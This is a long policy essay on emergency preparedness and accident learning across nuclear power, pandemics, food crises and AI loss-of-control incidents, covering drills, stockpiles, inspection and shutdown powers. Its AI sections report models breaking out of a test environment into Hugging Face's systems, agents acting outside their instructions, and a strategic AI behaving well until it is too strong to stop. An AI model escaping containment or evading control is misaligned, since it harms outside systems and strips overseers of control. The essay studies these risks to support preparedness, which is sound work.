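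Later events have cast some doubt on part of Lewis's case. In the same interview, he leaned only slightly in favour of medical masks for the public and worried that cloth ones might do harm. One reader later objected that people who followed Lewis would have been more likely to catch the virus than people who listened to the amateurs he was criticising. Another replied that a good outcome doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was good. Both can be right, but if confident amateurs repeatedly do better than cautious specialists, at some point their reasoning deserves credit too.

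Lewis's later view is more mixed. He still favours deferring to experts, but said that COVID-19 seems at first sight to support the case against it. He was fairly sure that rationalists and effective altruists had done better than the general population, and guessed that they had corrected their mistakes about how the virus spreads before most of the public health field did. He finds it much harder to say whether they generally outperform expert authorities.

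### Masks, travel limits and testing

In early 2020 the usual standards of evidence often pointed one way and precaution the other.

Before the pandemic, there were few good randomised trials of masks for the general public, and their results were mixed. Until 3 April, the CDC advised healthy people not to wear them, and the WHO waited until June to recommend them widely. Scott Alexander compares this to a joke paper in a medical journal, which noted that no randomised trial had shown that parachutes work. He put the chance that masks help at perhaps 80% and thought that was more than enough reason to wear a piece of cloth.

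Officials also worried that the public would buy up masks that hospitals needed. Home-made masks avoided this problem. In Czechia, volunteers sewed enough of them for the country to adopt masks within about a week. *How we failed* credits the campaigner Petr Ludwig with spreading the idea abroad and notes that he worked independently of the LessWrong community.

Later evidence supports wearing masks, though they helped less than some people had hoped. In a trial that covered about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, promoting masks raised their use from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. Surgical masks did better than cloth masks, whose effect was unclear. The precaution was therefore worth taking, although masks alone could not have stopped the pandemic.

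When the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against restricting travel or trade. Many specialists and several effective altruists thought such limits would only delay the virus and do more economic harm than good. A pandemic specialist in the rationalist community dismissed border closures in late January and later listed this among his mistakes.

The specialists were right about the delay from closing borders but undervalued it. If a closure stops 90% of infected travellers and cases at home double every three days, the epidemic reaches any given size about ten days later than it would with open borders. Taiwan used that kind of delay to find and isolate cases. The United States restricted travel from China, but infected people kept arriving from Europe, and officials could not test enough people to find them.

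American regulators wanted proof that each laboratory's COVID-19 test was accurate, which is normally sensible because a false negative can send an infected person home. But the CDC's own test had a faulty component, and most other laboratories could not legally use their own tests instead until 29 February. South Korea had approved a commercial test on 4 February and could soon test more than 10,000 people a day.

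The shortage of tests also distorted the evidence for other decisions. In February some Americans took comfort from the country's low number of confirmed cases, but so few people were being tested that the number would have been low even if the virus was spreading widely. Of the three measures, testing was the one with the most reason to move quickly, because it cost much less than a lockdown and officials could replace a bad test once they had a better one. With earlier testing, they would also have known sooner whether they needed harsher measures.

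### What one pandemic can show about a community

A single event is weak evidence about a community's judgement. Suppose an observer thinks a group is equally likely to be unusually good at spotting disasters or only average. If a good group would spot a given pandemic early 60% of the time and an average one 40% of the time, one success should raise the observer's confidence that the group is unusually good from 50% to only 60%.

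It is also easy to choose examples that favour either side. Lewis remembered rationalists inventing procedures for sterilising groceries and effective altruist offices putting copper tape on surfaces, as well as public health officials who were slow to accept how the virus spread. Either side will look foolish if its worst response is compared with the other's best, such as a rich government's worst policy with the best comment on a forecasting site, or the site's worst comment with Singapore's policy.

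A fair test would need forecasts that people wrote down before the outcome, for many outbreaks, including those that died out. It would have to count false alarms, such as the one in 1976, as well as successes. It would also have to record what people recommended, since Piper gave good advice while expecting the danger to pass.

The events of early 2020 show that a health agency can be far too slow to approve tests, and that amateurs can be right about masks when official advice is wrong. They do not show that public health as a profession can't act before it has proof, since the officials who screened passengers in Taiwan and ordered tests in South Korea belonged to the same profession as those in Atlanta.

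## Plans, drills and supplies for when prevention fails

South Korea could approve a COVID-19 test quickly in 2020 because it had changed its law after mishandling an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015. Nobody has time to write laws or train staff during an emergency, so the response depends heavily on what people prepared beforehand. Reactor operators must prepare and rehearse to keep their licences. Most health ministries can more easily neglect preparation, and AI developers have only recently begun to prepare.

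| Emergency | Who takes charge | Supplies | Rehearsals | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident | The operator on site; state and local officials outside | Iodine tablets, spare pumps and generators | A graded exercise every two years in the United States | Mainly the utility |
| Attack on a nuclear plant | Plant guards, then police and federal agents | Weapons, barriers and alarms | A mock attack at least every three years in the United States | Mainly the utility |
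| Nuclear war | Heads of government and armed forces | Public shelters in a few countries | Military exercises, but few for civilians | Mainly taxpayers |
| Pandemic | National governments | Vaccines, drugs and masks | Occasional exercises | Mainly taxpayers |
| Worldwide loss of sunlight | Nobody in particular | Grain for a few months | Almost none | Some governments and a few donors |
| Loss of control of AI | Mainly the developer | Little beyond the developer's own means of shutting a model down | A few discussion exercises | Developers, donors and some governments |

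### Emergency zones and graded exercises

American rules written after Three Mile Island set two emergency planning zones around each large reactor. Within about 10 miles, officials must be ready to evacuate people or tell them to shelter indoors. Within about 50 miles, they must be ready to keep contaminated food, milk and water from reaching the public.

Every two years, the plant and the surrounding state and local governments rehearse their response to an accident. NRC inspectors grade the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grades the response outside the plant. If the NRC finds that the plans no longer give reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and nobody fixes them within four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down. Utilities pay most of the cost, including fees that fund FEMA's work.

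The requirement can threaten a plant's existence. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham reactor on Long Island, and refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC eventually accepted the utility's own plan, but by then the utility had agreed to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

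Iodine tablets are the best-known supply for nuclear accidents. They fill the thyroid gland with ordinary iodine so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind. People need to take them shortly before exposure or within hours of it, so some governments distribute them to households in advance. In 1986 Poland gave iodine to more than 10 million children within days of learning about Chernobyl. The tablets do nothing against other radioactive substances, so they cannot replace evacuation or controls on food.

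Japan had zones and drills too, but it had planned for a smaller accident than the one at Fukushima. Its emergency zones extended 8 to 10 kilometres from a plant, but by the second evening the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. The local command centre was about 5 kilometres from the reactors and had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, so officials had to abandon it. About 50 patients from one hospital and its nursing home died during or soon after a chaotic evacuation. Staying indoors with proper care would probably have been safer for them.

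Since 2023, American rules have let developers of small reactors propose smaller emergency planning zones, which may end at the site boundary. This is reasonable in principle because a small core contains less radioactive material, but it makes public protection depend more on the accident calculations being right.

### Stockpiles and Britain's influenza plan

Health ministries also store supplies and run drills, but a drill that goes badly seldom has legal consequences. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US government handed out about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, from its national stockpile and did not fully replace them. In March 2020 the stockpile held roughly 12 million, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion in a year.

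In 2019 American officials rehearsed for a pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which an influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge and found that they lacked money and supplies. The exercise identified real problems, but COVID-19 arrived within months.

Britain had more time to act on its findings. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the worst weeks of an influenza pandemic. They concluded that the country's plans were inadequate for a severe pandemic. By June 2020 the government had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

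*The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the first report of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for "the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials assumed they could not stop such a virus from spreading, so they planned mainly for treating the sick and managing the dead. They did not plan for mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a lockdown, and ministers largely had to improvise all three.

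Official risk estimates reinforced this choice. The 2017 public risk register listed up to 750,000 possible deaths from pandemic influenza but only up to 100 from any other new infectious disease. Planners had taken SARS and MERS as evidence that a coronavirus outbreak would stay small, although a coronavirus that spread more easily was an obvious possibility.

Influenza symptoms usually begin about two days after infection, whereas those of the original COVID-19 virus took about five, which gave contact tracers more time to find people before they infected others. Britain had spent £424 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu, which does not work against coronaviruses. Its stockpile of protective equipment had no gowns, although in 2019 advisers had recommended adding them.

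Britain would have been better off with more laboratories, contact tracers, respirators and other resources useful against many diseases. But a plan meant to cover every virus can become too vague to rehearse. The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Britain held its largest so far, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, this time with an imaginary virus other than influenza.

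### Did the preparedness rankings predict anything?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54. New Zealand then kept COVID-19 deaths very low for two years, while the United States and Britain had some of the highest death tolls in the rich world.

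Early studies found that countries with higher scores had reported more COVID-19 deaths per person. That comparison is misleading, because rich countries tend to have older populations and to count deaths more completely. For example, imagine that the virus infects half the population in each of two countries of 10 million people, killing 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of other infected people. If 20% of the first country's population is over 65, it has 54,000 deaths. If only 4% of the second country's population is over 65, it has 14,800. If the first country counts every death and the second counts only a quarter, the second's official total is 3,700, and the first looks almost 15 times worse although the virus spread equally in both.

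Better studies still disagree. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for factors such as age. It found no meaningful link between the index and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, but countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

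Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) instead used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis. After adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher scores did tend to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States was a striking exception. Several of the researchers had helped create the index, so they had an interest in the result. Excess deaths are still a better measure than official counts when countries differ so much in testing, but the figures for the poorest countries are partly modelled estimates.

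The index was probably a fair guide to which countries had laboratories, trained staff and plans, but poor at predicting whether leaders would use them well. The United States had scored badly on access to health care and on public confidence in government, but the single overall score hid those weaknesses.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 is supposed to settle in advance some of what countries argued about during COVID-19, above all who gets vaccines. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and manufacturers that joined the system would offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they made during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices.

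None of this is in force. The rules for the exchange belong in the annex, which governments failed to finish by the May 2026 World Health Assembly and now have until May 2027 to complete. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. Even then, the WHO could not order a lockdown or a vaccination campaign, because the agreement explicitly rules out that power.

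The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and had already stopped taking part in the negotiations. It can still share samples and buy vaccines through deals with individual countries, but the WHO has lost much of its access to American disease specialists. Many of the world's leading vaccine companies are also based in the United States, which will have no duty under the agreement to help them join the exchange.

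### Refuges, food without sunlight and better masks

Existential risk researchers plan for disasters that would overwhelm any health ministry. Their oldest idea is the refuge, a place where some people could survive and later rebuild. In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), the philosopher Nick Beckstead doubted that building special refuges would add much, because submarine crews, people in government bunkers and isolated communities already serve partly as refuges. In most disasters people outside the refuges would survive too, and in the worst, such as a hostile superintelligence, a bunker would not help.

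Islands may be more practical. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) ranked island nations by how well they could close their borders and keep society working during an extreme pandemic. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland ranked highest. New Zealand's experience with COVID-19 supports the idea for a moderately deadly virus, although the country kept importing fuel, medicines and machinery throughout.

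Switzerland has gone furthest in building shelters, with places for more than its whole population of about nine million. It built them to protect people from bombs and fallout for days or weeks. The shelters could save many lives in a nuclear war, but they don't hold nearly enough food for years of failed harvests.

Food is the harder problem after a large nuclear war, if the nuclear winter hypothesis is right. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion people to starve. Ordinary reserves would help only briefly. A country with four months of food could make up for a halved harvest for eight months, but the cold might last for years.

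The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded in 2017, studies foods that need little or no sunlight. Factories could make sugar from wood and protein from bacteria fed on natural gas, and farmers could plant potatoes and other crops that tolerate cold. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated that within 9 to 14 months, seaweed farms could grow the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs. People could eat only part of the harvest because seaweed contains too much iodine, so the rest would be used for animal feed and fuel.

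Companies already sell bacterial protein as animal feed, and Asian farmers grow seaweed on a large scale. But nobody has shown that industry could expand either so quickly while trade and power supplies were failing. The Alliance's own funding is insecure, and in April 2025 it appealed for $800,000 to avoid cutting half its programmes. As a first step, American law has since 2022 required the federal government to assess global catastrophic risks and prepare a strategy for meeting people's basic needs.

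Protective equipment is closer to ordinary use, and some American hospitals adopted reusable rubber respirators during COVID-19. Biosecurity groups want governments to store these respirators for the workers who keep food, water and power flowing, so those workers could stay on the job even if a new virus had no vaccine. The respirators filter out particles regardless of which virus is on them, so planners would not have to guess the right disease. At an assumed price of $30 each, equipping 50 million workers would cost $1.5 billion, or $100 million a year if the respirators lasted 15 years. No large country has yet stored enough for all such workers.

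### AI emergencies without an agreed trigger

Plans for an AI emergency are much more recent. The first American exercise for one took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The exercise focused on attacks by hackers rather than a model that escaped control.

A year later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers did not agree on the best warning signs. They also warned that containment might fail if a system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed, and recommended that developers write procedures for escalating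 a problem and practise them regularly.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises in April and June 2025, in which participants took assigned roles and talked through an imaginary crisis. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the first, held in Washington. Players representing the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, the Chinese government and others received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

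Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded from the two exercises that policymakers understood the consequences of losing control far less well than the companies and researchers did. That is plausible, but nobody graded the players against a standard, as evaluators do in reactor drills. The exercises are more useful for finding missing plans than for measuring how well a government would perform.

European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the ministers' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. They had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were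 facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. In the second round, a rival published an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the ministers lost the influence they had over a single company.

A reactor operator avoids the first problem by comparing instrument readings with limits set in advance. AI has no equally clear readings, and legal definitions are a poor substitute. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on LessWrong, points out that part of the European Union's definition of a serious incident depends on whether someone has breached laws that protect fundamental rights. Officials could hardly determine that in the first hours of a crisis.

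### Who could order a shutdown?

In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The practices include building ways to stop an agent quickly, running drills, scoring the severity of incidents and notifying the government. The agencies left a common severity scale for future work, so a company can follow the advice and still use its own definition of an emergency.

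Few governments have clear powers to step in if the company fails. California may be among the first to get them. In November its outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are not yet law, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). TIME reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants British officials to be able to restrict public access to a model in an emergency, because they might otherwise have to rely on laws written decades before such models existed.

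Funding is also short. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) puts the budget of the US government's main centre of expertise on advanced AI at about $10 million a year, compared with $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Both budgets are small next to the cost of the models these bodies would have to assess in a crisis.

AI companies have begun planning for the aftermath of a disaster, partly to protect themselves. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have privately worked through how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, power or water. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it did not treat the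 scenarios as inevitable. Hospitals and water companies would benefit more from practising how to work without their computers than from this kind of planning.

### China's four phases

China was the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level, according to The Strategist, an Australian security publication. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that this brings AI into an established four-phase system. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for early signs, contain the harm, and finally rebuild and learn from what happened.

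In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee added guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe what to do in each phase of an incident. That is more structure than most countries have, but much of it concerns familiar problems such as cyberattacks and tampering with models. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced systems. A provincial official would find little guidance in them on what to do about a model that was copying itself.

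### Adapting international emergency law

An AI model can cause harm in many countries at once, and governments have no general channel for a rapid joint response. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, found this gap when the AI system Grok generated sexualised fake images across borders and each country acted separately. One exception is a round-the-clock network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but only members can use it, and only for police cooperation.

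*We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, summarises the legal scholar Jon Truby's argument that states already have duties to prevent serious harm to other countries and to protect life. Building on these duties, he proposes a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication.

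Existing treaties would already cover some AI disasters. The International Health Regulations apply to an outbreak whatever its cause, including a pathogen designed with AI. The nuclear notification convention would apply if an AI system caused a reactor accident that spread radiation abroad. Neither covers a model that disables banks or copies itself onto foreign computers. Both also rely on governments to report, but a private company would probably know about an AI incident first.

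Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting agreements now and adopting them when a crisis makes governments willing. It cites a 2016 deal to cut back certain refrigerant gases, which moved quickly because the United States had led work on a draft years earlier. It also suggests extending the crisis arrangements of existing bodies, such as the Financial Stability Board, and creating teams of experts from allied countries, much as the WHO sends doctors to outbreaks. Courts and legislatures would supervise any emergency powers. These proposals are more realistic than a new world agency, but a crisis may not bring quick agreement. Even after COVID-19, governments have spent years on one annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

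### Why AI safety concentrates on prevention

Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that there is extensive research on making AI safe, but very little on what to do once a system is operating outside human control. Even work on emergencies can focus mainly on prevention. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes.

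This follows from what many in the field fear most. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people will have to control a superhuman AI correctly on the first critical try. A system better at strategy than its operators could behave well until it was too strong to stop, and then leave them no time to respond. If disaster would happen that way, a drill would be useless, and the money would do more good in alignment research.

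But smaller failures are more likely, and some have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. They took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intruder, cancelled the stolen credentials and fixed the weaknesses. CNAS says OpenAI apparently did not know its models were responsible until Hugging Face described the attack publicly. A rehearsed system for tracing agents and alerting other companies could have helped OpenAI find out sooner.

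Joseph Carlsmith's estimates, although he made them to argue that AI is an existential risk, also support preparing a response. They imply a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does over 1 trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and a 40% chance that such damage then grows until humanity has permanently lost power. The chance of a huge disaster that people manage to stop is therefore:

13.5% × 60% = 8.1%

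The chance of one they fail to stop is 5.4%. If better preparation lowered the 40% to 30%, his total risk of existential catastrophe would fall from 5.1% to about 3.9%. Someone who expects no chance to recover from the first serious failure would put the 40% close to 100% and doubt that any plan could lower it much. The two sides disagree mainly about how many catastrophes would be containable at first.

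Practising for small incidents could also mislead planners, as preparing for influenza did in Britain. A team that has learned to switch off one company's model may be unable to stop thousands of copies on private computers. The safest investments are those that work whatever the cause. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its network is better prepared for a rogue AI, a hacker or a faulty software update.

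## Learning from accidents and outside inspection

Investigators can usually explain an accident within a year or two. Getting people elsewhere to change is harder, because they have to believe the same thing could happen to them, and someone has to check that they follow through. American reactor owners created their own inspectors after Three Mile Island. Health ministries get advice from outside reviewers but can ignore it. AI companies began letting outside evaluators work in their offices only in late 2026.

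### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

In September 1977, a smaller version of the Three Mile Island accident occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut off the emergency supply. The fuel was not damaged, because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and an operator noticed the leak after about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that had designed the reactor, urged his employer to send new instructions to similar plants. The company had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators made the same mistake. They took more than two hours to stop the leak.

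The presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also collects reports of failures and near misses and shares the lessons, so a warning like Dunn's should now reach every plant.

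INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the heads of the other utilities, who have good reason to care because the public tends to judge the whole industry by its worst plant, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this mutual dependence. INPO's inspections also affect what a plant pays to the industry's mutual insurer.

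Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's senior managers were to blame, and its two top executives soon left.

### Chernobyl and safety culture

Soviet engineers also had a warning. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers told other plants with the same type of reactor and promised new operating limits, but nobody imposed them. In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl ran a badly planned test with some safety systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, power surged and the reactor exploded.

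Later that year, an advisory group to the IAEA introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident, meaning the shared habits by which an organisation puts safety ahead of output. In a plant with a good safety culture, for example, an operator who doubts an instrument stops the work and expects the manager's support. The group at first blamed mainly the operators, but in 1992 it gave more weight to the reactor's design and found a poor safety culture among designers and regulators as well.

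Safety culture is hard to measure. Inspectors can count overdue repairs and ask staff whether they feel free to report mistakes. But if staff at one plant report more mistakes than staff at another, they may be more careless or more honest. After an accident, investigators can also be too quick to conclude that the culture must have been bad.

In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which now includes nearly every company that runs a commercial reactor. Engineers from other countries review each plant and report privately to its managers, much as INPO's teams do. The association cannot fine or close a plant. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member at the time of the accident there, and the association has since reviewed plants about every four years instead of every six.

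### Did inspection make reactors safer?

The NRC has also stationed resident inspectors at American plants since 1978, usually at least two per site. They can enter any area without notice, question staff and read records. They are not allowed to own shares in the utility, and they normally move on within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Inspectors cannot close a plant themselves, but the NRC can close one based on their reports.

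The plants improved after 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Average output rose from 56% of the maximum to about 90%. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the industry "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation", but adds that federal regulators are an important check on it.

Researchers cannot easily tell how much of the improvement was due to inspection, because INPO, the resident inspectors, better control-room simulators and many new NRC rules all arrived within a few years of one another. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no unreviewed plants for comparison.

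Utilities also had a commercial reason to run their plants well. When some states deregulated electricity, about half of American reactors passed to owners who had to compete for sales. Hausman (2014) found that safety at these plants did not get worse and by some measures improved. An idle reactor earns nothing, so its owner has a strong reason to prevent faults that shut it down. The incentive is weaker for an AI developer, because a model with a hidden flaw can sell well for months, and thorough testing delays its launch.

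Government and industry inspectors can also miss the same danger. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let the owner wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

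### Are serious accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He pointed to two properties: complex interactions, where parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see at the time, and tight coupling, where one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in.

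| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Assembly lines, post offices | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research companies | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons |

Perrow thought that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling were bound to fail sooner or later. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions. Operators need freedom to deal with surprises, but in a tightly coupled system they also need to follow central instructions exactly. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

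A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this reasoning. They observed air traffic controllers, aircraft carrier crews and the staff of a nuclear plant, who did complex, dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Leaders in these organisations put safety first, trained people constantly and paid for overlapping checks. Authority could pass to whoever understood the problem best, so even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could halt a landing. Researchers called these "high reliability organisations", and hospitals later tried to copy their methods.

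The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The armed forces had the money, discipline, training and backup systems that high reliability theorists recommend, and Sagan expected the record to support their theory. Instead, he found a long series of near misses, several during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

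On 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, apparently a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped the aircraft by driving towards them and flashing his headlights.

Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape was simulating an attack just as a real satellite came into view. Simulated data also caused the false alarm of 1979, so the military had not fully learned the lesson in 17 years.

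Sagan also described a safety measure that could have made an accident worse. In the 1960s a bomber regularly circled near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could tell commanders whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. There was no nuclear explosion, but one could have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

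Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. People failed to learn from mistakes partly because officers played them down to protect their careers, secrecy kept lessons from other units, and inquiries often blamed junior staff.

La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had described how some organisations achieve unusual safety and had never promised that accidents could be ruled out. No American weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which the group can reasonably count in its favour. But Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, so even a long period without one can't refute it. The near misses show that a good safety record doesn't justify relaxing, since luck helped keep some of them from becoming disasters.

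Perrow classed research companies as complex but loosely coupled, because researchers can usually stop an experiment and think. AI agents leave less time for this. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models averaged roughly 160 actions an hour. A company could regain some of that time by making agents wait for a person's approval before they use outside networks. This would slow the agents' work, and it would help only if the person had time to understand each request.

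### Why health reviews are forgotten

Health officials have well-designed ways to study their failures. In an after-action review, the people who handled an outbreak or exercise compare their plans with what happened and recommend changes. Since 2016, governments have also been able to request a Joint External Evaluation, which the WHO introduced after the West African Ebola epidemic. Outside experts visit for about a week and score the country from 1 to 5 in areas such as laboratories and surveillance. The WHO publishes the results, and the government is supposed to write a plan to fix the weaknesses. More than 100 countries had volunteered for one before COVID-19.

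Reviewers often find the right problems, but their findings don't always lead to change. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) found that American emergency services kept reporting the same failures of communication, planning and leadership from one disaster to the next. *Post-Ebola Reforms* (Moon et al., 2017) compared seven major reports on the Ebola epidemic and found that they largely agreed on what to change, but that governments and international agencies had done too little of it.

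One reason is that legislators approve money during an emergency and let it run out afterwards. In early 2018, with its Ebola funding about to expire, the CDC prepared to cut back its work on preventing outbreaks in 39 of 49 countries, including China. Staff also move to other jobs, and ministers rarely gain anything from carrying out recommendations about a crisis their predecessors faced.

Enforcement is another reason. The WHO can't require a country to accept an external evaluation or act on one. Recent amendments to the International Health Regulations created a committee to help governments comply, but it can only advise. A health ministry faces no equivalent of INPO's insurance premiums. Governments suffer when an outbreak spreads from a badly prepared neighbour, but they have no regular way to charge that neighbour for the risk beforehand.

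South Korea's reform of test approval after MERS lasted because it was a law, which stays in force until repealed. Recommendations to keep stockpiles or train staff last only if each new budget funds them.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers now have many small failures to learn from. New cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions have emerged every week or two since late August 2026, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that, to improve safety, they have slowed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

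Voluntary schemes could spread such lessons between companies before the law requires it. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from older schemes, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They use incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to support five recommendations for industry bodies and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary schemes can use AI companies' expertise and resources well. The industry bodies they address include the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded in 2023. INPO's role would be hard for the Forum to copy, because AI companies have no mutual insurer, no shared liability for one another's accidents and no regulator like the one that closed Peach Bottom.

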